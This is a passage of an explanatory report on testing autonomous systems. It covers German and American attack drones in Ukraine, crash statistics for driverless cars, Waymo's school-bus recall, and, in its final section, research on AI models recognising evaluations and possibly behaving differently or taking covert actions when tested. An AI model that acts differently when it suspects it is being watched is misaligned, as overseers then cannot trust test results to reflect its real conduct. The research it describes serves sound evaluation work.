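The formula assumes that the simulator's average error is the same in use as in the matched trials. An enemy can quickly make this false. Suppose the Russians introduce a new camouflage net that the simulator does not include. The simulator still predicts 80% and the engineers still subtract 16 points, so they report 64% with a margin of 10. If the module's true success rate against the new net is 45%, it falls outside the reported range of 54% to 74%. The margin accounts only for chance variation in which 50 trials the engineers flew, so it does not widen when the enemy changes tactics.

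The engineers need new matched trials. Suppose they fly 20 attacks against the new net, and nine succeed where the simulator predicted 16. The corrected success rate is now 45%, with a margin of error of 21 points, compared with 22 from the real trials alone. The simulator is almost useless for narrowing the estimate until someone adds the net to it.

Changing the module can have the same effect, because the old 16-point correction may not fit a retrained version. Repeating every real trial after an update would be expensive and reusing every old result would be unsafe, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want ways to identify which earlier comparisons remain useful.

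The choice of trials can also bias the correction. The staged programme described earlier has range crews test mostly in conditions where the simulator's results are uncertain, because they learn most there. If the simulator is also least accurate in those conditions, a correction based on those flights will be too large for ordinary attacks. Engineers can adjust for how often each condition occurs in use, or keep a separate set of randomly chosen trials to estimate the overall rate.

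Even a sound correction describes only average performance. The simulator may reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 flights, but 50 real trials are too few to confirm how often it occurs. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their method as one part of validation, alongside separate tests of rare, severe outcomes and known failures.

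## How much live operations can prove

An army at war can judge a drone without a simulator by counting how often it hits, but the records make this difficult. For the HX-2, a German attack drone, the figures from the front differ greatly from those from test ranges.

### The HX-2 at the front and on the range

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a drone that weighs 12 kilograms and has a stated range of up to 100 kilometres. Its software picks out possible targets, the operator confirms one, and the drone flies to it on its own, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). Germany pays for the HX-2s that Helsing supplies to Ukraine.

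The two worst figures about the drone come from leaked documents. One of these documents is a presentation, dated 20 November 2025, that a unit in Germany's defence ministry compiled and Bloomberg saw. According to the presentation, as reported by Kyiv Post, only 25% of HX-2s managed to launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Helsing's drones for Ukraine also lacked the components for three AI functions they should have had, according to the presentation: finding targets by camera, guidance on the way, and guidance in the final approach. The ministry replied that its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Bloomberg also reported that jamming cuts the link between the drones and their operators, but its sources for this were three unnamed people, according to European Pravda's *Media: Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*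 (2026).

The other document went from Ukraine to the German ministry, and the newspaper Die Welt reported its contents. The HX-2 hit its target in only five of 14 cases, partly because of unstable video and awkward touch controls, according to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so crews had to fly it dangerously close to identify anything. Militarnyi attributes the misses mostly to problems unrelated to Russian air defences, while Defence24 blames Russian jamming. Defence officials and company representatives responded that the data came from an earlier configuration of the drone.

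Helsing (2026) rejected Bloomberg's article on the day it appeared. It said that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use after the tests, and that the unit that ran the tests had asked for more than 1,000 more drones. It also said that hit rates in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya had been at or very close to 100%. It denied that many of the drones failed at take-off. By Helsing's own account, soldiers used the drone at the front before Ukraine approved it for use there, which looks like live testing.

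The results from test ranges support Helsing. In a secret German trial at Munster in October 2025, the HX-2 scored 17 hits in 17 launches, according to leaked results described in Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, later spoke of a hit rate above 90% for the HX-2 and a rival drone. American soldiers flew 17 HX-2s in a 2026 exercise in Lithuania and scored 15 hits and two near misses, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine*. The good results probably don't depend on the manufacturer's experts, because in Kenya Helsing's staff carried out only the first of 15 missions and British soldiers did the rest, according to Molinelli's *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (2025).

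| Place | Hits | 95% interval for the hit rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 13% to 65% | Leaked Ukrainian document |
| Munster range, Germany | 17 of 17 | 80% to 100% | Leaked trial results |
| Exercise, Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 64% to 99% | US Army |

Five hits in 14 attempts could be partly luck, so the interval for the HX-2's true hit rate at the front runs from about 13% to 65%. If the true rate were 13%, a crew would have only about a 2.5% chance of scoring five or more hits in 14, and if it were 65%, the same chance of scoring five or fewer. To learn the rate to within five percentage points, the army would need about 350 attempts.

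Even so, luck does not explain the gap between Ukraine and Munster. Together, the two sets contain 31 attempts and nine misses. If the drone were equally likely to miss in both places, the chance that all nine misses would fall among the 14 Ukrainian attempts is about one in 10,000. Something differed, but we can't tell from the figures whether it was the jamming, the weather, the crews or the version of the drone.

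The counting method may also have differed. A drone that never leaves its catapult is a miss in some tallies and is left out of others, and neither Militarnyi nor Defence24 explains which rule the Ukrainian document followed. If all 14 drones had launched, but only a quarter of the HX-2s that crews set up could launch, then only about 9% of those set up would have hit anything.

The 25% figure is even harder to interpret because the press accounts do not give the number of attempts. One launch in four tries would give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 81%, while ten launches in 40 tries would give 13% to 41%.

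The missing AI functions matter more than any of these percentages, because a drone flown without its AI tests only the catapult, the motors, the radio and the crew. If the German presentation was right and the 14 attempts involved drones flown without their AI, the most quoted combat figures about an "AI drone" provide no evidence about its AI.

### Where the HX-2 stood in late 2026

By October 2026, Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year and demand was growing, according to an unnamed industry source quoted in Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026). But in a reply published by DW in July, Helsing said the drones had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment. Both statements can be true if most of the missions came later. Neither includes a hit rate, and Helsing did not answer when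 DW asked for one. According to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, soldiers of the 59th Brigade say in a Ukrainian state media video that about 80% of launched drones hit, but this is one unit's estimate.

Germany has not accepted combat use as a substitute for its own trials. In November 2026 the HX-2 attack drone completed the live-warhead phase of its qualification at the Meppen test centre, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit. The rest of the qualification is still to come. Until the drone passes, Germany's firm orders cover only the drones it needs for the tests, because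 parliament made passing a condition of buying more, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

### Anduril's failures in combat and on the range

The American company Anduril has had failures in both settings, and journalists often report them together. They are different kinds of evidence.

Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, small reconnaissance helicopters, which struggled against Russian electronic warfare. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person with direct knowledge of the matter, who said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming would disrupt flight plans. In 2023 Anduril sent about 100 of its Altius drones, winged aircraft that can carry a warhead. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using them in 2024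 because they kept losing their links and missing targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Anduril maintains that its drones hit many Russian targets, and Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch.

The range failures became public in November 2025. That month, an Altius drone released from a US military plane over Florida dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and another spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters learned of both crashes from an Air Force test summary. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* lists other setbacks that The Wall Street Journal covered in *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software stopped themselves because they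 had not followed their instructions. In August, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

Anduril replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot". According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company says the reported incidents are a small part of the thousands of tests that more than 200 engineers carry out each year at six sites, and calls them an essential part of progress. In one Altius trial, engineers found that faulty software was making the launch tube recoil dangerously. They corrected it, and an Altius flew successfully two days later.

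This is a good defence of range failures. Engineers go to a range to find faults, and a company that never crashed anything there would probably be testing too gently. Albergotti (2025) concludes in *Anduril CEO: Incumbent defense contractors are ‘fighting dirty’* that if failing some tests is the worst thing about Anduril, the company is doing very well. But the defence does not apply to the SSU's complaint, which concerned drones that Ukrainians were already using against the enemy.

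Outsiders also cannot check whether failures are a small share of the tests. Journalists found a handful, but others may not have become public, and the thousands of tests include different products and different kinds of trial. Anduril told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many of its test flights had failed. A single successful flight after a repair is also little proof that the repair worked. If a fault spoils one launch in five, the next launch has an 80% chance of succeeding even if the engineers have repaired nothing.

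Anduril's best argument for learning in combat is the Ghost's successor, the Ghost X. The company says that jamming early in the war left many drones, from various makers, with hit rates of 10% to 15%, and that it redesigned the Ghost with advice from Ukrainian soldiers. It says the Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. The Altius has also continued to develop. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026) reports that in a US test in August 2026, a Black Hawk released a group of Altius-700s that found targets and exchanged data among themselves. This was another test on a range, so it does not show whether the drones would now keep their links at the Ukrainian front.

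### Proving that a serious failure is rare

Hits and misses are common, so a few hundred flights are enough to measure their rates fairly well. Bystander deaths should be rare, and it takes much longer to show through live operations that they are.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need a run long enough that this chance falls to 5%:

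(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. For the 17 perfect launches at Munster, that limit is 3/17, or about 18% (the exact calculation gives 16%), so a drone that misses one time in seven could still have produced that result. To show that the vehicle-recognition module attacks a bus on no more than one flight in 10,000, an army would need 30,000 flights without such an attack.

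Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

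A fleet with a perfect record needs the fewest miles, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. If the cars are truly 20% safer than human drivers, they need about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement, and about 43 people would die over that distance, according to the figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Testing a fleet in real traffic takes far fewer miles for less severe outcomes, such as injuries, than for deaths. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. A fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

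The main reply to RAND is that engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road, from simulation, closed tracks and the design itself. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with the driving record, updating an initial degree of confidence as results come in. In one example, the method reduces the requirement from 275 million miles without a death to 69 million. This is a strong argument for staged testing, since each earlier stage shortens the live one. But the reduction is justified only if the earlier evidence is sound. If engineers were confident because of a simulator that left out wet dust, 69 million miles would be too few.

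RAND's problem gets worse when a car's code changes. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that the change invalidates the evidence from earlier miles. Taken literally, this would mean starting again from zero after each update. A small correction to the radio software presumably leaves most of the evidence intact, but after retraining a learned model, engineers cannot easily tell which miles still count.

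A car company can also compare its fleet with national figures for human drivers, but an army has no comparable public figure for how often human drone pilots attack the wrong vehicle.

### Why combat records can mislead

These calculations assume that somebody recorded every attempt correctly and that past attempts resemble future ones. Combat often breaks both assumptions.

On a test range, testers know which object under the camouflage net is a tank, but at the front the evidence may be a few seconds of video. When the HX-2 crew that DW visited hit a truck, a reconnaissance drone filmed the strike, which provided a second view. But the crew's commander told DW that the HX-2's software cannot determine whether a target is already destroyed. A strike on a burnt-out truck could therefore be recorded as a hit. So could a strike on a truck full of civilians, because a hit rate measures only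 whether the drone reached what it aimed at, not whether anyone should have attacked it.

Drones that disappear cause a different error. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and 40 lose their links before the attack. Of the other 60, 48 hit. The unit may report a hit rate of 80%, but only 48% of its launches produced a known hit. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if every lost drone missed, to 88%, if every lost drone hit. More flights would not narrow this range. The lost drones are also likely to be the ones that met the heaviest jamming, so the missing data are from the conditions engineers most need to understand.

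Crews also choose when to fly. The crew that DW visited chose a day based on wind, rain and cloud, and stopped the test when the sky clouded over and navigation became difficult. It hit the truck on a later mission, in better weather. Suppose a drone succeeds on 80% of flights in clear weather and 30% under cloud. A unit that makes 90% of its flights in clear weather would record a 75% success rate, but an army that has to fly under cloud half the time would get 55% from the same drone.

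The bias can also make a drone look worse than it is. Rozouvan's source said some units value the HX-2 because it can reach targets near Donetsk where jamming stops drones that depend on the satellite network Starlink. If commanders save it for the hardest missions, its record will look worse than that of a weaker drone that flies only easy missions.

Secrecy also limits which results outsiders see. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss Anduril's drones with Reuters because the law restricts information about how well weapons perform. The restriction is reasonable, since a published list of faults would help the Russians. But it leaves the public with leaks and company statements, which contain only the results that someone chose to release.

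The label "battle-tested" can be easy to get. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, said in The Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’* that sellers offer companies three-day trips for about 3,800 euros, including a unit to evaluate their product. He said most of the trips go to a region west of Kyiv, far from the front, and "There's no gauntlet test that you do." The article appeared before the state's Test in Ukraine programme began, so his description may no longer hold for every company.

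Finally, updates change the system while people are still measuring it. Helsing said in 2026 that it was adapting the HX-2 to new jamming, so five hits in 14 may describe a version that is no longer in use. Good results can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a unit makes 30 attempts a month with a drone that hits about a third of the time, and receives new software every month. Its estimate for each version will have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the next version will arrive before the unit can collect enough data to narrow it. The unit can combine the months only by assuming that the updates made no difference, but its commanders want to know whether they did.

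An army could correct much of this easily. Crews could log each drone before launch, with its software version, the weather and the intended target, and count every drone whether or not it came back. A unit with two versions of the software could pick one at random for each mission, so that neither version got all the easy missions. The identity of many targets would still be uncertain, and tired crews would have to keep the log.

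### What live use shows well

Live operations are much better at exposing faults than at establishing safety, because a single failure proves that a system can fail, but a short run of successes does not rule failure out. Common faults appear quickly. If three-quarters of launches fail, a crew has a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure in its first three attempts.

Live operations also reveal conditions that nobody had thought to test. If both sets of leaked figures are right, the HX-2 launched on all 17 attempts at the German range in Munster but on only a quarter of attempts in Ukraine, so the German tests had not exposed whatever went wrong at the catapult. The crew near Pokrovsk had trouble connecting the drone to its ground station. Their senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, said this happens occasionally with this type. Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first.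 According to Karpyuk, the company responded to the soldiers' comments, and the HF-1 has since hit more than half of its targets in that sector.

Testers could have found other faults without using the system in combat. Anyone examining the camera on a workbench could have seen that it had no zoom, and checking the software before delivery would have shown whether it included the AI functions.

Once combat has revealed a new condition, testers can often reproduce it where nobody is at risk. In autumn 2026 Helsing took the HX-2 to a European Union trial at a Portuguese military camp, where it attacked moving targets while jammers blocked satellite navigation throughout its approach. The company told Rozouvan that the drone achieved a "100% strike rate" over three weeks, though the article doesn't give the number of flights. Helsing described only the jamming of satellite navigation, whereas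 Bloomberg's sources had complained of jamming that cuts the link to the operator, and a drone that withstands one can still fail under the other.

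## What driverless cars show

Driverless cars provide much of the evidence that armies lack. They have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, companies must report crashes, and researchers can compare the results with police records of human drivers. The two best-known American developers also took different approaches, with Waymo's resembling staged testing and Tesla's closer to learning on live operations.

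### Two routes to a car without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. Its engineers test the driving software in simulation and on closed courses, where staff stage situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The cars then go onto public roads with trained safety drivers who are ready to take control. Waymo removes the drivers one area at a time, and it opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

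Waymo needs state permits, but otherwise it decides for itself when software is ready. It checks each release against approval guidelines called the Safety Framework. In collision-avoidance tests, it compares the software with a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger. This standard is stricter than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also prepares a safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe enough to drive without a human.

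Tesla started with its customers' cars. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In Tesla's *Earnings call Q3 2025* (2025), chief executive Elon Musk described millions of cars that "with a software update become full self-driving cars". The owners' driving also supplies data. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, put the total at 12 billion miles in July 2026 and said engineers pick out unusual cases and train the software on them.

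In June 2025 Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026. By the end of September the robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results.

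Waymo and Tesla both use simulation and public roads. Waymo keeps learning on the road after it removes the driver, and some of its faults have been discovered only there. In 2025 Elluswamy presented Tesla's learned simulator, which generates new camera views as the software steers, so engineers can replay an old failure with new software. The main difference between the companies is that Waymo had trained employees supervise its unfinished software, while Tesla mostly used customers.

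### The safety records in 2026

The table uses Waymo's and Tesla's own figures, plus an estimate for Tesla's robotaxis from Fortune (2026). Tesla's figures come from Electrek and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). All rates are per million miles.

| Fleet | What counts | Rate | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
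| Waymo, same miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Tesla robotaxis, about 0.8 million miles to mid-January 2026, nearly all with monitors | All reported crashes | 17.5 | 2.0 or 4.4 |
| Tesla customers' cars, supervised | Major collisions | 0.19 | 1.5 (all US drivers) or 0.45 (Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features) |

Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could explain a count of three if the true average were nearly nine, but not if it were 58. The result for deaths alone is much less certain, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

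To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates and counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it.

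The comparison has other limits. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, its cities get little snow, and the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Its cars drive only on city roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers now on those streets, but they don't show that the software would do as well in a snowstorm or an unmapped town. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat it, and journals have reviewed earlier versions of the method.

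Tesla's result depends heavily on the benchmark. Its supervised self-driving cars go about 5.3 million miles between major collisions, eight times as far as the average US driver. But they go only 2.4 times as far as Teslas that people drive by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which go about 2.2 million miles. Much of the larger gap may therefore exist because Teslas are newer than the average car and have different owners. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery".

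Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is more valid and says the national figure only reinforces it. *Article 39*, Tesla's summary of studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the software on than in hand-driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Even this comparison may mislead, because owners choose when to use the software, just as drone crews choose when to fly. Owners may turn it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction.

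### Why nobody can rank the two companies

Ranking both companies would require them to count the same events. American rules require operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes, while most crash figures for human drivers include only crashes that police recorded. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers would seldom report such minor collisions to the police.

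The most quoted figure for Tesla's robotaxis is that they crashed about eight times as often as human drivers. Fortune reached it by comparing 14 robotaxi crashes in about 800,000 miles with one human crash per 500,000 miles. Against Tesla's own estimate of one minor human collision per 229,000 miles, the ratio is about four. Both ratios probably make the robotaxis look worse than they were, because the human figures leave out many small bumps, but nobody outside Tesla could tell by how much. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (February 2026) reported that Tesla had withheld every crash description as confidential business information, while Waymo and three other companies provided detailed ones. Tesla had also taken five months to add to one report that the crash had sent someone to hospital.

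Later filings look better. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two crashes between mid-June and mid-July, in which human drivers hit stationary robotaxis and nobody was hurt. But the fleet had driven only about a quarter of a million miles without monitors by the end of June, judging by the eightfold growth reported for the following quarter. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, an average human driver would have less than one injury crash in that distance. The same benchmark puts serious-injury crashes at about one in six million miles, so even 2 million miles is too little to measure them.

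Crash rates also depend on the roads driven. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as high. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, while Tesla's supervised miles include long, easy stretches of them.

Human supervision is the hardest difference to correct for, because Tesla's 5.3 million miles between major collisions measures the software and the driver together. If the software alone would crash every 100,000 miles and drivers prevented 98% of those crashes, the supervised cars would crash once every 5 million miles, but removing the drivers would make crashes 50 times as frequent. If the software alone would crash every 2.5 million miles and drivers prevented half of those crashes, the supervised rate would be the same, but removing the drivers would only double it. More supervised miles cannot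 distinguish these cases, so engineers have to examine each occasion when a driver took over and work out, usually in simulation, what the car would have done next.

Twelve billion supervised miles are weaker evidence about a car without a driver than the number suggests. Musk first indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough for safe unsupervised driving and later said about 10 billion, according to Electrek, but no total can show whether unsupervised driving is safe unless engineers know how many crashes the drivers prevented. Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about driverless cars, but it doesn't prove that staging produced the good results, since Waymo also uses more types of sensor, maps its roads in advance and limits where its cars can go.

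### The school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 cases, according to Michigan Public (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was still crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more cases.

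Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its engineers had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

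The fault came from two features that each made sense on its own. Waymo had presumably tested the release before deploying it, so either its tests did not include this combination or they did not mark it as a failure. A simulated school bus is easy to build, and a test could require the car to stay put until the stop arm folds in. But somebody has to think to recheck that rule after changing the prediction software. The failure therefore suggests a gap in the tests more than an inaccurate simulator.

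Waymo found the fault fairly quickly through live monitoring. The first known case was on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company finished updating the cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. But a single software release had already put the fault into its whole driverless fleet. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

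Waymo said the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses and refused the district's request to suspend service when children were travelling, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and Austin's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News. Federal investigators later added a case from 25 March.

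One of the January cases had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software fix may have worked as intended, but the human backup failed. The board has yet to determine the probable cause.

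On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the regulator keeps the total confidential and has not found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

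The regulator's statement shows that violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. If the cars had ten violations in the two months before the update and twelve in the six months after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by 60%. To judge the fix, outsiders would need the date of each violation and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus.

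None of this appears in Waymo's injury rates, because the cars hit nobody while passing the buses. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still break a rule that exists to prevent a rare disaster. (In January 2026 a Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026), but NHTSA is investigating that separately.)

Two earlier cases show what can go wrong with human supervision and with disclosure. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's distraction and criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, since people tend to stop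 watching a machine closely after it has performed well for hours. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permits after accusing it of withholding information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

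### What carries over to weapons

The supervision problem also applies to the vehicle-recognition module. If operators must confirm each target, a low rate of wrong strikes may reflect good software or attentive operators. Removing the confirmation step would show which, but an army should first examine the detections that operators rejected, just as Tesla's engineers need to examine the moments when drivers took over.

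Waymo's change to its prediction software had no obvious connection with school buses, yet it altered how every car treated them. An army that sends a retrained module to all its drones at once could likewise give them all a new fault. It could limit the damage by updating a few drones first, and its regression tests should cover the most important prohibitions even when a change seems unrelated to them.

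Waymo's statistical success would be much harder to repeat with military drones, because an enemy tries to defeat them, while other drivers aren't trying to defeat Waymo's cars. Waymo can combine miles from several years and expect next month's roads to resemble last month's, but most data from several years of drone flights would involve jammers and camouflage that the enemy had since replaced.

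A car can also usually stop and ask a person when it is unsure, a safe option that a drone often lacks. The Waymo car in Austin did this, although it got the wrong answer. A drone that loses its link in the last seconds of an attack cannot ask anyone, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it should continue or break off.

Finally, people outside the company record what driverless cars do. Cameras on Austin's school buses filmed the violations, and the district reported them to the police and the press, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo. The cars also usually survive a crash with their data intact. An attack drone, by contrast, destroys itself when it succeeds, and the people it hits by mistake can rarely report the error to the army that launched it.

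## Whether AI models behave in tests as they do in use

The vehicle-recognition module behaves differently on a test range than at the front only if the images differ. General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, handle many kinds of written task and can operate other software. They can also infer from the wording of a task that it is probably a test, and may then act differently.

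People already use these models for work in which mistakes are dangerous. The Pentagon wants its suppliers' newest models within 30 days of release. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had used it to find many thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks.

Suppose an army tests a model as a planning assistant in a simulated war. If the model detects that the war is simulated, it might reject an unlawful strike that it would have proposed in a real one, which would give the army false confidence. Or it might propose reckless strikes because no real people can die, which could be a false alarm. More accurate terrain would not necessarily help, because the model might detect the simulation from an invented village name or an unusually tidy set of orders.

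### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The records covered AI conversations and coding work. The models' AUC, the measure used in the hospital trial described earlier, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. But the researchers asked for the distinction directly, so the scores don't show how often models make it unprompted or act on it.

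Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that edited the reasoning models write before they act. In one, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

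A model may also detect that a prompt looks like a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models.

### What the 96% figure means

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

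The figure shows that the model considered the possibility, not that it believed it. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because the model could raise the same suspicion in 96% of ordinary conversations. Results for an older model make that unlikely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 wrote about being in an alignment test in only 0.018% of real chats, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the type of test.

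The figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's own audit addresses this more directly. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

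If the model said it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only about 20 runs in 500 would be left for comparison. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could be as high as 14%. It might also have recognised some of those tests without mentioning it.

Evaluators could try suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, then run the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an independent reviewer may not have. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

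### Tests that reach real people

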